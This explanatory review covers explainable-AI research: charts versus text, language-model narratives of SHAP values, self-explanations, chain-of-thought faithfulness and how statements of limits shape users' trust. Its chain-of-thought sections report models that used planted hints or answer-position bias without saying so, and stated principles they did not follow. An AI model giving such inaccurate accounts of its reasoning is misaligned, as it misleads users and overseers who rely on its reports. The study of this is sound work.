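In the credibility experiment, adding text to the charts raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, and adding speech raised it by 16.7. Adding charts to the text raised accuracy by only 2.4 points, and adding them to the speech lowered it by 0.3. Neither combination was significantly better than the same words without charts. Wang added pictures to text, so these last two results are the closest comparison, and they show no significant benefit from pictures either.

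The experiments also measured different outcomes. The charts did not lower accuracy, and the illustrations removed gains in trust and attitude. Both could happen in the same system, since a loan officer might find illustrated text less trustworthy and still make the same decisions.

Combining modalities seems to help in some other settings. Robbemond and colleagues cite an experiment in which people played crisis managers after an earthquake and had to tell rescue workers where the victims were. Text together with speech worked best. They also cite work on in-car information systems, where drivers drove better and reacted faster when information came in more than one modality. Unlike someone reading about a film recommendation, these people had to watch something else or handle a lot of information quickly, so a second channel gave them another chance to notice it. Neither experiment was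 about explanations of a model, so they support the general idea of combining modalities more than any particular design.

A picture can also show something that is hard to put into words. Robbemond and colleagues describe work by Park and colleagues in which visual and textual explanations complemented each other in systems that answer questions about images. A highlighted region shows where in the image the evidence is, and a sentence can state what the system inferred from it. The illustrations in the film study probably did not complement the text in this way.

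A study could test this account by giving loan officers the same written explanation in four versions: alone, with a decorative picture of a bank, with a bar chart of the contributions already given in the text, and with a chart of something the text leaves out, such as how the applicant's debts compare with other people's. If pictures distract people, all three additions should make decisions worse. If repetition is the problem, the chart of the contributions should lead to worse decisions than the chart with new information. But if only the last version improved decisions, the officers might have needed the extra fact rather than the chart. To check this, the study would need a fifth group that reads the fact as a sentence.

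## Explanations that language models write

The sentences in such a study need not come from a researcher. A lender could have a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, write to its officers and applicants. The sentence "Her debts counted against her" could then be any of the following:

- A verbalised explanation: the lender's scoring model calculates the score, a method such as SHAP calculates the contributions, and the language model puts these numbers into words.
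- A self-explanation: the language model itself decides on the application, then gives reasons when the lender asks for them.
- Part of a chain of thought: the language model makes the decision, and the officer sees the text it produced before answering.

The verbalised explanation comes with a separate record of its content, the list of contributions, while a self-explanation or a chain of thought gives the officer only the text.

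### Contributions in words

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-4o to turn SHAP values into sentences. The model received each feature's name, value and contribution, with a note on what the numbers meant. For a living area of 2,090 square feet with a contribution of 16,382.07, it might write that the space "increases the predicted house price by about $16,400".

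For the loan applicant, a language model could write: "Your debts took 14 points off your score, which cancelled out the 8 points for your income and the 6 for your time in the job." Every number matches her list of contributions, so the sentence is faithful to it.

It could also write, "Your debts took 14 points off your score because people who owe this much often miss their payments." The first half is correct, but nothing on the list supports the second half. That claim may be true of the lender's past borrowers, but the contributions show only how much her debts changed the score. An applicant who reads the sentence can't tell which part came from the scoring model and which part the language model added.

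When a language model rewrites a list of feature contributions as text and adds nothing, the contributions are the content of the explanation and the wording is its presentation. If the text also gives a cause that is not in the list, that cause is new content, which can be found by comparing the text with the list.

Some researchers want more than a restatement of the numbers. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes descriptions, which restate the scores in prose, from narratives, which organise them into a story with causes and effects. SHAP values supply some of the causes, such as debts lowering a score, but the language model has to find the connections that turn a list into a story elsewhere.

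Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 for plausible, fluent stories about why a model might have made its predictions. In one published story, a man whose loan application the model rejected lives in his own house, but according to the data he rents his home. Anyone with the data can catch this mistake, but assumptions are harder to check. Five of the data scientists they surveyed objected that the stories contained assumptions that were not necessarily correct.

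Researchers have partly automated the checking. In *How good is my story?* (2024), a second language model extracts the claims from a narrative for comparison with the SHAP table. The researchers treat assumptions separately, because the table can't confirm or refute them. Zytek and colleagues used GPT-4o as a grader. Its accuracy grades matched human judgements for 96% of 50 test narratives, but it was less reliable with words such as "larger". A contribution doesn't show whether a file is large compared with other files, and the grader gave one set of narratives in this style zero for accuracy. "Your unusually high debts" would raise the same problem for the lender, because the list has no figures for other applicants.

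Making narratives more fluent can make them less accurate. Zytek and colleagues defined fluency as how well a narrative matched the style of a few examples, and scored fluency and accuracy out of 4. Without examples, GPT-4o's narratives scored 4.00 for accuracy and 2.47 for fluency. With five handwritten examples, accuracy fell to 3.11 and fluency rose to 3.64. Some of this fall may come from how accuracy was graded, since examples containing "larger" encourage wording that the grader marks down. With one handwritten example and three that the system had generated and screened for accuracy, the narratives scored 3.80 for accuracy and 3.70 for fluency, so most of the loss in accuracy seems avoidable.

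### Reasons a model gives for its own answer

Suppose the lender replaces the scoring model with a language model. It rejects the application and, when asked why, writes that the applicant has too much debt. To check whether debt was the reason, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings or test its behaviour on other applications.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe how Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked for its method, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying.

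*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, calls self-explanations "questionably faithful" and argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit them, partly because a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. The paper also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse. If researchers request explanations for only one group of participants in a user study, the two groups may therefore also receive different answers. Researchers can avoid this by generating each answer once and showing it to both groups.

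The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In their experiment, a language model answered a question, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. An observer then predicted the model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

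gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicted 70% of a lender's decisions without explanations and 79% with them, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

The gain was between 11% and 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Explanations from other models that gave the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations draw partly on information that outsiders lack.

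However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all the observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

The observers in this experiment were five language models, and people might benefit more or less than they did. The test also concerns only the model's behaviour. Someone who believed Claude's account of how it adds would correctly predict that it answers 95 to 36 + 59, although the account leaves out part of how Claude got there. In the terms of Nauta and colleagues, a self-explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour even if it describes the model's reasoning poorly.

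### Is chain of thought an explanation?

Many researchers treat chain of thought as a view of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that used it and estimate that about a quarter also presented it as a way to interpret the model. They argue that it isn't sufficient for this purpose, because a chain of thought that people can rely on must meet three requirements:

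- Its steps must be sound.
- The answer must depend on them.
- They must include all the relevant causes of the answer.

They cite failures of each. In one chain of thought, a model gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the correction. In another, researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still gives 12 as the square root of 144. In the third, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing example multiple-choice questions whose correct option was always in the same position. The models often picked that position for the next question too, but their chains of thought never mentioned it.

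Barez and colleagues suspect the cause is that a language model carries out many calculations in parallel, while a text presents one step after another, so the text can describe at most some of the calculations. They still recommend chain of thought for communication, as long as researchers verify it before treating it as an account of the model.

Their standard for faithfulness is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's because it also requires correct reasoning. If a lender's model refused everyone born on a Tuesday and its chain of thought stated this rule, the text would be faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard but not by the stricter one.

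### Tests with planted hints

Much of the evidence comes from a test in which researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C." If the answer changes to C, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. For the lender, the hint could be a note from the branch manager recommending refusal. If the note changed the decision but the chain of thought discussed only debts, the officer would misunderstand why the model refused the loan.

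Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on two reasoning models, which are language models trained to produce long chains of thought. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. In the 10,276 cases where the answer changed to the hinted one, models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests, as possible reasons, more explicit hints, broader criteria and changes to the model since the earlier test.

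The figures also depend heavily on how the texts are scored. Young's main scorer was a language model that judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent only the remaining cases to language models, gave an average of 82.6% for the same texts. For Qwen3.5-27B, the main scorer gave 68.3% and the second procedure gave 98.9%. The acknowledgement rate also varied with the type of hint, from 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key to 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

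Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers that users see. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. He interprets the gap as models suppressing the information. But the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so their replies may simply have been too short to mention the hint. In either case, a participant who sees the chain of thought may learn very different things about a model's decision than one who sees only the final answer.

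### Omission or falsehood

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A chain of thought that leaves out the professor's opinion may still accurately report other parts of the reasoning. Nauta and colleagues draw the same distinction, between correctness and completeness.

One study tested three small models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. By the hint test, at least 80% of their chains of thought were unfaithful. The study then applied other tests to these supposedly unfaithful chains of thought, including one that removed a single reasoning step from what the model had learned and checked whether its answer changed. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the testable chains of thought contained a step whose removal changed the answer. The share was consistently lower for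 Gemma.

They also generated many chains of thought for the same question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma and below 50% for the two Llama models. They take the increase with more attempts as a sign that the hint was often missing only because the text was incomplete, but repetition alone produces most of this increase. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. At that rate, a loan officer who reads one chain of thought would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

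In the version published in July 2026, which adds reasoning models, Zaman and Srivastava write that they "do not claim all CoTs are faithful", only that a CoT isn't proved unfaithful by failing to mention a hint. That limited claim seems right. But an explanation that omits the branch manager's note could mislead the officer as much as a false statement would.

Chains of thought can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, including cases where a model used different reasoning to support the same answer to two contradictory questions. Reasoning models did better but were not entirely faithful. However, Mayne and colleagues reached the same positive conclusion when they gave their observers chains of thought instead of self-explanations. A chain of thought can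 therefore be informative about a model's behaviour, but readers should not treat it as a full record of the model's reasoning.

### Which definitions the texts satisfy

Part of the dispute is about what the word "explanation" means. The table shows how the earlier definitions would apply to the three cases, again inferred from the wording of the definitions.

| Definition | Verbalised contributions | Self-explanation | Chain of thought |
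|---|---|---|---|
| Output of an explanation method | Yes, if the language model counts as part of the method | Only if asking the model counts as a method | Yes, in the usage of the seminar on evaluation |
| Nauta and colleagues: understandable presentation of reasoning, functioning or behaviour | Yes | Yes, even if incorrect | Yes, if people can follow it |
| Miller: answer to a why-question | Yes, if the text gives causes | Yes, and the user can ask another question | Not usually, since it works on the task before anyone has asked why |
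| Pragmatic view: good answer for this audience | Yes, if it suits the reader | Yes, if it suits the reader | Only for readers who can use it |
| Mittelstadt and colleagues: approximation with known limits | Only if the text also states the limits of the contributions | No, nobody can say where it is accurate | No, for the same reason |
| Visser and colleagues: descriptive information and its presentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

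Dhar and colleagues use "explanation" for the whole process, from technical examination of the model to communication with the user. With verbalised contributions, examination and communication are separate steps, so a researcher can find out which one went wrong. A lender that uses a self-explanation communicates with the user without first examining the model.

Peter Clark proposes that an explanation is a well-founded argument for a conclusion, which suits chain of thought better than most of the definitions in the table. Barez and colleagues discuss a similar view, using the example of a model that makes a diagnosis by copying from similar cases but justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check that justification and may find it useful, but it would not help an auditor find out whether the model copies.

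### How readers respond

Martens and colleagues compared stories written by GPT-4 with SHAP plots in a survey of 68 people, who judged a model's decisions about credit. When asked to pick the best one-sentence summary of a decision, 83.8% chose correctly with a story and 33.8% with a plot. The prompt told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, which probably made this question easier to answer with a story. When asked how a change in two features would affect the decision, 64.7% answered correctly with a story and 48.5% with a plot. The two formats did not differ significantly on a third question, about which statement matched the explanation. Each question was about a different applicant, so some of the differences may come from the cases.

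In another survey, 66 people without data-science training found the stories convincing 93.2% of the time. Data scientists, who also saw the SHAP values, found them convincing 77.8% of the time. The data scientists may have been more critical because they could check the stories against those values, or because they knew more about models.

Explanations of uncertainty have had a smaller effect on readers' opinions. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) asked people to rank explanations from an ordinary prompt and from two versions of the team's own method, CLUE. The average rank for helpfulness was 2.03 for the ordinary prompt and 1.89 and 1.87 for the CLUE versions, where 1 is best. Agreement between the raters was only moderate to low, so these small differences are weak evidence. Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language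 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its utility, which is whether it helps people achieve their goal. A ranking shows which explanation people found helpful, but not whether it helped them judge a claim correctly.

The length of a chain of thought is not a reliable sign of its faithfulness. Young reports that unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but he found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness among the 12 models he tested. The model with the longest chains of thought ranked tenth for acknowledging hints, and the one with the second shortest ranked second.

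Even careful readers may misunderstand how a model uses its chain of thought. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 about simple maths problems. For each of 50 questions, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. The researchers had determined the answer by deleting each earlier sentence and having the model continue from there. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

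In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the earlier sentence that gives the distance made no difference, perhaps because the model could still read the distance in the original problem. The deletion test therefore misses support that the model has from two places. Participants who chose the sentence with the distance had understood the argument but were wrong about which words had made the model write the later sentence.

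## What researchers tell participants about a system and its limits

Researchers also tell participants things about the system that no model or explanation method produced. In an experiment with the lender's officers, for example, the researcher might tell them before they see any predictions that the model often misjudges self-employed people.

Visser and colleagues treat such a remark as presentation in their definition of an explanation and as content in their overview of descriptors. They also list the framing of a task among the contextual factors that influence trust from outside the system, and researchers mostly frame a task through its instructions. (These classifications are from their 2023 preprint. Visser and colleagues published a journal version in 2025.)

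### Statement, speaker and delivery

The remark fits all three categories because it has three parts:

- The statement is the claim about the system, such as "The model was right for 65% of self-employed applicants." This is content.
- The speaker is whoever participants believe is making the claim, such as the lender, the software's developer or the researcher.
- The delivery is how the claim reaches them. They might hear it before the session, see it in bold above every application or find it on the fourth page of a consent form. This is presentation.

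Who is speaking should be a separate category. A lender that admits its model does badly with self-employed people has something to lose, so a reader may reasonably find the admission more believable than the same sentence from a rival lender. A researcher has a different kind of authority, because participants are likely to assume that the person running the study knows whether the system works.

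### Where participants learn about the system

Statements about a system can reach participants at almost any point in a study. The examples are invented.

| Where | What a participant in a loan study might learn |
|---|---|
| Recruitment text | The study tests "a powerful new AI" for lenders |
| Consent form | The system is experimental and may make mistakes |
| Instructions | The system has trouble with self-employed applicants |
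| Training examples | The system gets all four practice cases right |
| Stated accuracy | A label next to each prediction gives the accuracy as 85% |
| Feedback | The system was wrong about the last applicant |
| Spoken answers | An assistant, when asked, replies that the system is "usually right" |

Practice cases can mislead participants even when every statement in them is true. A model that is right 65% of the time has an 18% chance of getting four random cases all right (0.65⁴), and a model that is right 85% of the time has a 52% chance. A participant who sees four correct predictions therefore has some reason to think the model is good. If the researcher picked those cases because they were easy to follow, the participant's conclusion is reasonable but based on a biased sample.

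Delivery can also vary within one project. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, ran the same experiment in a laboratory and online. They told the laboratory participants about the AI's support aloud, whereas online participants read the information and had to summarise it to show they understood it. Researchers can put instructions like these in an appendix for others to check, but they can include an assistant's replies to questions only if someone wrote them down.

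### Two versions of the loan instructions

Suppose that a researcher gives applicants one of two texts about the lender's model:

- Version A: "In a test on past loans, 85% of the system's predictions were correct."
- Version B: "In a test on past loans, 85% of the system's predictions were correct. For self-employed people, 65% were correct."

A self-employed man whom the model has refused would probably take the 85% in version A as the chance that the model is right about him, since nothing in the text suggests otherwise. He would learn from version B that mistakes are more than twice as common for people like him (35% against 15%), which gives him a reason to ask for a manual check.

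Version B also contains news for everyone else. If the average is 85% and one group is below it, the other group must be above it. A reader who knows that 20% of the cases are self-employed people can work out the figure for employees:

(85% − 0.2 × 65%) / 0.8 = 90%

An employee should therefore trust the model slightly more after reading version B, and a self-employed person should trust it much less. A researcher who averages trust across all participants might find only a small change and conclude that the statement of limits had little effect, even if every participant responded sensibly.

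Even from version B, the man can't tell how likely it is that his own refusal was a mistake. Suppose the test included 100 self-employed borrowers. The model would have refused 50 of them, of whom 25 repaid, and approved the other 50, of whom 10 did not repay. That makes 35 mistakes and an accuracy of 65%, but half of the refusals were wrong. Stating that half of the refusals were wrong would be more useful than either version, both to him and to an officer who has to decide which refusals to check.

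### Stated accuracy and the accuracy people see

Researchers give participants accuracy figures more often than they describe other limits. Visser and colleagues name nine papers that used accuracy to describe a system, including one from 2019 by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach. They name one paper, by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, that described a system's limitations.

A participant who receives feedback can judge a system's accuracy from both the stated figure and its record during the session, and the two can disagree. Suppose an officer reads that a model is 85% accurate, then sees it get 13 of 20 cases right. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would do that badly only about 2% of the time, so she has good reason to doubt the figure, at least for the kind of case in front of her. Without feedback, she would notice a mistake only when she already knew the answer.

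Researchers sometimes cause the mismatch between the accuracy they state and the accuracy participants see. Cohen and colleagues selected ten puzzles so that the AI was right on six, which let them study good and bad advice in a short session. If participants in such a study were also told the model's accuracy on a standard test, that figure could be correct and still not match the model's accuracy on the selected cases. Researchers who select cases should therefore report which of the two accuracies they gave participants.

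Percentages are also hard to interpret. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) used a loan-prediction task to test whether analogies help people understand a system's stated accuracy. A lender might, for example, compare its model's 85% accuracy with that of a weather forecast. But people trust weather forecasts to different degrees, so they would interpret the comparison differently. A follow-up study by He examined this kind of difference. The dissertation also concludes that analogy-based explanations can create an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do, and that this can lead them to over-rely on the system.

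### Drivers with different introductions

Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) tested introductions to an automated driving system. Forty people took a 17-minute motorway drive in a car that drove itself but sometimes needed the driver to take over. Beforehand, one group received an introduction meant to raise trust in the system, and the other received one meant to lower it. Participants could do a task unrelated to driving between traffic situations. Taking over was optional in the first and third situations, but in the second the driver had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle.

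The introductions produced medium-sized differences in reported trust. People in the group whose introduction promoted trust spent less time looking at the road and the instruments and more time on the other task. In the critical situation, they took control 1.15 seconds later on average, and their minimum time to collision was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group. If the groups were the same size, chance alone would put all six collisions in the promoted-trust group about 1% of the time.

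According to the published summary, the group with promoted trust had higher odds of overruling the automation when this was optional, by a factor of 3.65 in the first situation and 5 in the third. This fits badly with the other results, because people who trusted the system more and watched the road less would be expected to overrule it less often. The evidence from gaze and from the critical situation is more coherent.

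### A bad description that did not lower expectations

Another experiment had almost the opposite outcome. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) flashed a letter on a screen for about a twentieth of a second and asked people to press a key to show which of two letters it was. Each person did this 400 times. The researchers told them that an AI was on for half of the trials and adjusted the task to their performance and stress, which electrodes on their fingers measured. There was no AI in either half.

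Of the 64 people in the analysis, 33 had read that the system was new, untested, "unreliable" and "risky", and that it had worsened earlier users' performance and raised their stress. The other 31 had read that it was reliable and safe, and that it improved performance and reduced stress.

Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and both did slightly better when they believed it was on. Kloft and colleagues analysed the responses with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual collection of evidence until there is enough to choose. According to this analysis, participants collected evidence faster in the half with the supposed AI. They still had a high opinion of it afterwards.

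This is a placebo effect, a real change caused by belief in an inactive treatment. Earlier studies had found such effects with positive descriptions. Kosch and colleagues, for instance, reported that people who expected an adaptive AI to help them felt they had performed better, and Villa and colleagues found that high expectations of a sham system led to riskier decisions. Unexpectedly, an unfavourable description made no difference. A moderate effect can easily go undetected in groups of 31 and 33, but an online replication with 95 people again found that negative descriptions did not change expectations.

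Negative descriptions do have an effect in some settings. Kloft and colleagues cite a video game study by Halbhuber and colleagues, in which descriptions of latency, the delay between a player's action and the game's response, lowered expectations and worsened both performance and the experience. Players know what latency does to a game, but it is less obvious how an "unreliable" AI would interfere with recognising a letter. This may be why the warning had no effect, though neither study tests that explanation.

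### An instruction to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau tested guidance on how to use a system. Across four experiments, 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online sorted either geometric shapes into two types or pictures into real and AI-generated ones. They first worked alone and then with advice from a simulated AI, at least a day later in the laboratory versions. The AI's advice had a 90% chance of being right in the first three blocks. This fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three blocks and returned to 90% in the last three.

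All participants read that the AI had done very well in a validation test but could make mistakes. One group read that they should use its classifications. The other group also read that its mistakes can be very obvious to humans and that intuition is a useful guide to less obvious ones, so they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The researchers measured performance with d′, a statistic that is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling the two categories apart. Advice raised d′ by 0.89 in the first group and 0.85 in the sceptical group. Correct advice helped the sceptical group slightly less than the first group (1.4 against 1.5). Wrong advice lowered d′ by 0.64 in the sceptical group and 0.68 in the first, but this difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The two groups accepted the AI's advice about equally often.

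The abstract describes this as worse performance, while the discussion reports no overall change but a slight tendency to worsen. The discussion fits the figures better, particularly since performance tended to improve in one of the four experiments.

Part of the reason may be that the advice was right for most of the session. Someone who copied every answer while the AI was 90% right would have scored a d′ of about 2.6, if the AI's errors were evenly divided between the two categories. Both groups scored about 2.0 in those blocks, so they would have done better by deferring more. In the middle blocks, where the AI was right 60% of the time on average, copying would have produced about 0.5, and both groups did much better by using their own judgement. No general level of scepticism suits both cases, so participants needed to know when the AI had become unreliable, and they couldn't learn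 that from the instruction.

### General warnings and specific limits

The three experiments are hard to compare, partly because none included a group that received no evaluation of the system. Körber, Baseler and Bengler compared a favourable introduction with an unfavourable one, so either could have caused the difference. Kloft and colleagues compared favourable information with unfavourable information, and Peters and Scharlau's "information only" group received a recommendation to use the AI. These studies therefore measure how the effects of two statements differ, but not the effect of adding one.

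The studies also differ in what participants could do with the warning. A driver who doubts the automation can watch the road, but someone who has read that an AI is "risky" has no equally obvious response when a letter appears for a twentieth of a second.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong's *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) offers a way to make warnings more useful. It proposes three principles for writing behaviour descriptions, which are statements about how a system performs on a particular group of cases. A description should be actionable, so that users can tell whether to rely on the system and how to override it if it is wrong. It should be simple enough to remember. It should also be significant, meaning that it covers behaviour that is common or has serious consequences.

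"The system can make mistakes" is simple, but people can't act on it. A better description for loan officers would be "The system is wrong about one in three self-employed applicants, usually because it refuses people who would repay." An officer who reads this knows which files to check and which way the model usually errs. The description also covers nearly half of the model's mistakes. Self-employed people make up 20% of applicants, but they account for 7 of the 15 mistakes the model makes in every 100 applications.

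Visser and colleagues summarise other ways to prevent too much trust, suggested by researchers working on human–robot teams. These include examples of the system's failures, its performance history, and an alarm when a mistake is likely. An alarm reaches users when they need it, and timing may also matter for ordinary warnings. Peters and Scharlau cite a study by Metzger and colleagues (2024) in which a disclaimer before a conversation with a language model did not change people's attitudes to its output, and another by Bo and colleagues (2024) in which disclaimers that stayed visible throughout reduced over-reliance. The studies differed in other ways too, so it would take an experiment to test whether timing explains the different results.

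### What the system is called and who is speaking

In the letter experiment, the task, screen and pace were the same in both halves of the session, and only what people had heard about the AI differed. Telling people that an AI was active changed how they performed, which is a reason to be careful about using the word "AI" with participants.

An "AI" label can also lower people's opinion of a work. Kloft and colleagues cite a study by Ragot and colleagues in which people rated AI-generated art less favourably when it was labelled as AI-generated than when it was labelled as human-made. Together with the letter experiment, this suggests that the label's effect varies, perhaps because people expect a computer to be good at adjusting a task and bad at making art.

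Changing a name can also change the content. The lender could call its model "an AI", "an algorithm" or "a points table". Officers could infer from "points table" that the model adds and subtracts points, but they couldn't infer this from the other two names. An experiment that compared "AI" with "points table" would therefore test the effect of this extra information together with the effect of the name. Comparing "AI" with "algorithm", each followed by the same description, would be a fairer test of naming.

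The effect of the speaker is also hard to isolate. *The Explanation That Hits Home* (2024) explored how 20 people perceived written and spoken explanations, some from people and some from an AI, of why a remark might be subtly sexist. Tone, grammar, the sophistication of the argument and its relation to the user all affected how participants saw an explanation, but the effect depended on who they thought had written it. A study this small can identify what people notice, but not how large the effects are.

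Participants also used those features to guess the author. A researcher who attributes a warning to "the lender's risk manager" therefore can't assume that participants believe the attribution. If the warning reads like a chatbot's reply, some may decide that a chatbot wrote it. The researcher should ask participants afterwards who they thought wrote the warning.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

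In 1962, the psychologist Martin Orne gave the name "demand characteristics" to the cues participants use to work out what an experiment is meant to show. Participants who guess the purpose may act accordingly, often to be helpful. Statements about a system are an obvious source of such cues. For example, an officer who reads that people trust the model too much before rating her own trust can easily tell which answer would please the researcher.

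A placebo effect occurs when a belief about the system changes someone's experience or performance, whereas demand characteristics occur when a belief about the researcher changes how someone answers or behaves. The letter experiment could contain both. Each participant did the task with the AI supposedly on and off, and answered questions about which would go better, so they could easily tell that the two were being compared. Wearing electrodes for an AI that adapts to stress may also have suggested that the researchers expected it to help, regardless of the written description. Faster collection of evidence is harder to fake than a high rating, but someone who wants to help can still concentrate more.

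In the driving experiment, the collisions are the result least likely to come from participants trying to please the researchers. The gaze data are more ambiguous, because a driver who has heard good things about the automation might think she is supposed to work on the other task.

The experiments on scepticism provide some evidence against a strong effect of this kind. If participants had simply tried to please the researchers, those told to be cautious would have reported more distrust, but the two groups' ratings were about the same overall. In the laboratory versions, Peters and Scharlau also promised €40 to each of the three best performers, which gave participants a reason to aim for correct answers rather than answers the researchers would welcome.

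Measuring distrust separately from trust also makes results easier to interpret. Peters (2025), in *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the two can exist together, as when someone uses a system willingly but checks its answers. A warning might make officers check the model's answers more without making them less willing to use it. A single scale from distrust to trust might miss that change or show it as a loss of trust.

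A better control group can help separate the effect of a warning's content from the effect of being warned at all. One group of officers could read that the model does badly with self-employed people, and another that it does badly with people who have recently moved house. The warnings would have the same length and tone, so any general hint to be careful would affect both groups equally. If each group mainly checked the kind of applicant described in its own warning, the content must have made a difference. Some officers might still check those files to please the researcher, but that would not explain the result if the predictions they overruled in those files were mostly wrong. One of the two warnings would have to be false, so the researcher would need to tell participants the truth afterwards.

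### Background or part of the explanation?

Peters and Scharlau helped write the broad definition of an explanation, which covers any descriptive information about the model. The list of descriptors includes model performance and the classification itself. Everyone in their experiments had read instructions that reported the AI's results in a validation test. Yet Peters and Scharlau treated these instructions as background and describe the experiments as containing "only the classification without any descriptors or XAI methods".

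There is a good argument for not counting shared instructions as part of the explanation. Participants need instructions to do the task, and a sentence that everyone reads cannot cause a difference between groups on its own. If every sentence of the instructions counted as part of the explanation being tested, nobody could tell which sentence a result was about. Researchers who want to know whether bar charts are clearer than tables should give everyone the same instructions and concentrate on the charts.

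The opposing argument is that a sentence can influence a result even when everyone reads it. Suppose the model makes seven mistakes about self-employed applicants. Officers who receive neither a warning nor confidence scores correct one of them. Officers with the warning correct four, because they check those files by hand. Officers with confidence scores, which are low for the same applicants, also correct four, and those with both still correct four. A researcher who gives everyone the warning will find that the scores make no difference, while one who gives it to nobody will find that they prevent three mistakes. Both experiments are properly controlled, but their results differ because of the warning, which each researcher held constant. Only a study that varied both the warning and the scores would show that the effect of one depends on the other.

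Mittelstadt and colleagues' position adds a second reason. If an approximate model explains reliably only when people know its limits, a list of feature contributions without those limits is an incomplete explanation. A researcher who omits the limits and finds that the list misleads people has shown that incomplete explanations mislead, but might wrongly blame the method that produced the list.

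Larkin and Simon's test can help researchers separate background from content in the instructions. The researcher deletes a sentence and asks whether participants could still infer everything about the model that they could before. They could without "Press the left arrow to refuse the loan", so that sentence is background. Deleting "The system did very well in a validation test" would remove information about the model's performance, so that sentence is content, even if it appears on a page headed "Instructions".

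Researchers don't have to vary content in every study. In the comparison of charts and tables, they can reasonably give every group the same statement of limits, provided they report its wording, who made it and when participants received it. If the statement differs between groups, it is part of what the study tests, and researchers would be wrong to describe the result as an effect of feature contributions. The same applies when researchers test whether people can tell good predictions from bad ones, because a statement of limits may help people do so.

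A study meant to predict how loan officers will behave at work should give participants the same statement about the model and its limits that officers will receive on the job. Officers whom a researcher has carefully briefed for ten minutes may rely on the model quite differently from officers who were sent a password and a one-page guide.

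## What users of deployed systems are told about limits

Whoever writes that one-page guide usually works from documents that other people wrote. Suppose the lender bought its model from a software company, which tested it on past loans. The test included 100 self-employed borrowers, and the model was right about 65 of them. By the time a self-employed man receives a refusal, several people have described the model to each other. The table gives invented examples of what they might write.

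| Document | Text | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software company's test report | "Self-employed: 65 of 100 correct. 25 of 50 refusals were wrong, and 10 of 50 approvals." | Nothing |
| Software company's documentation | "Accuracy is 85%. It may be lower for some groups, such as self-employed people." | How much lower, and that most of the mistakes are refusals |
| Lender's guide for officers | "The model is 85% accurate. Use your own judgement in unusual cases." | Which group |
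| Officer's screen | "AI-generated score. Check before you decide." | Any figure |
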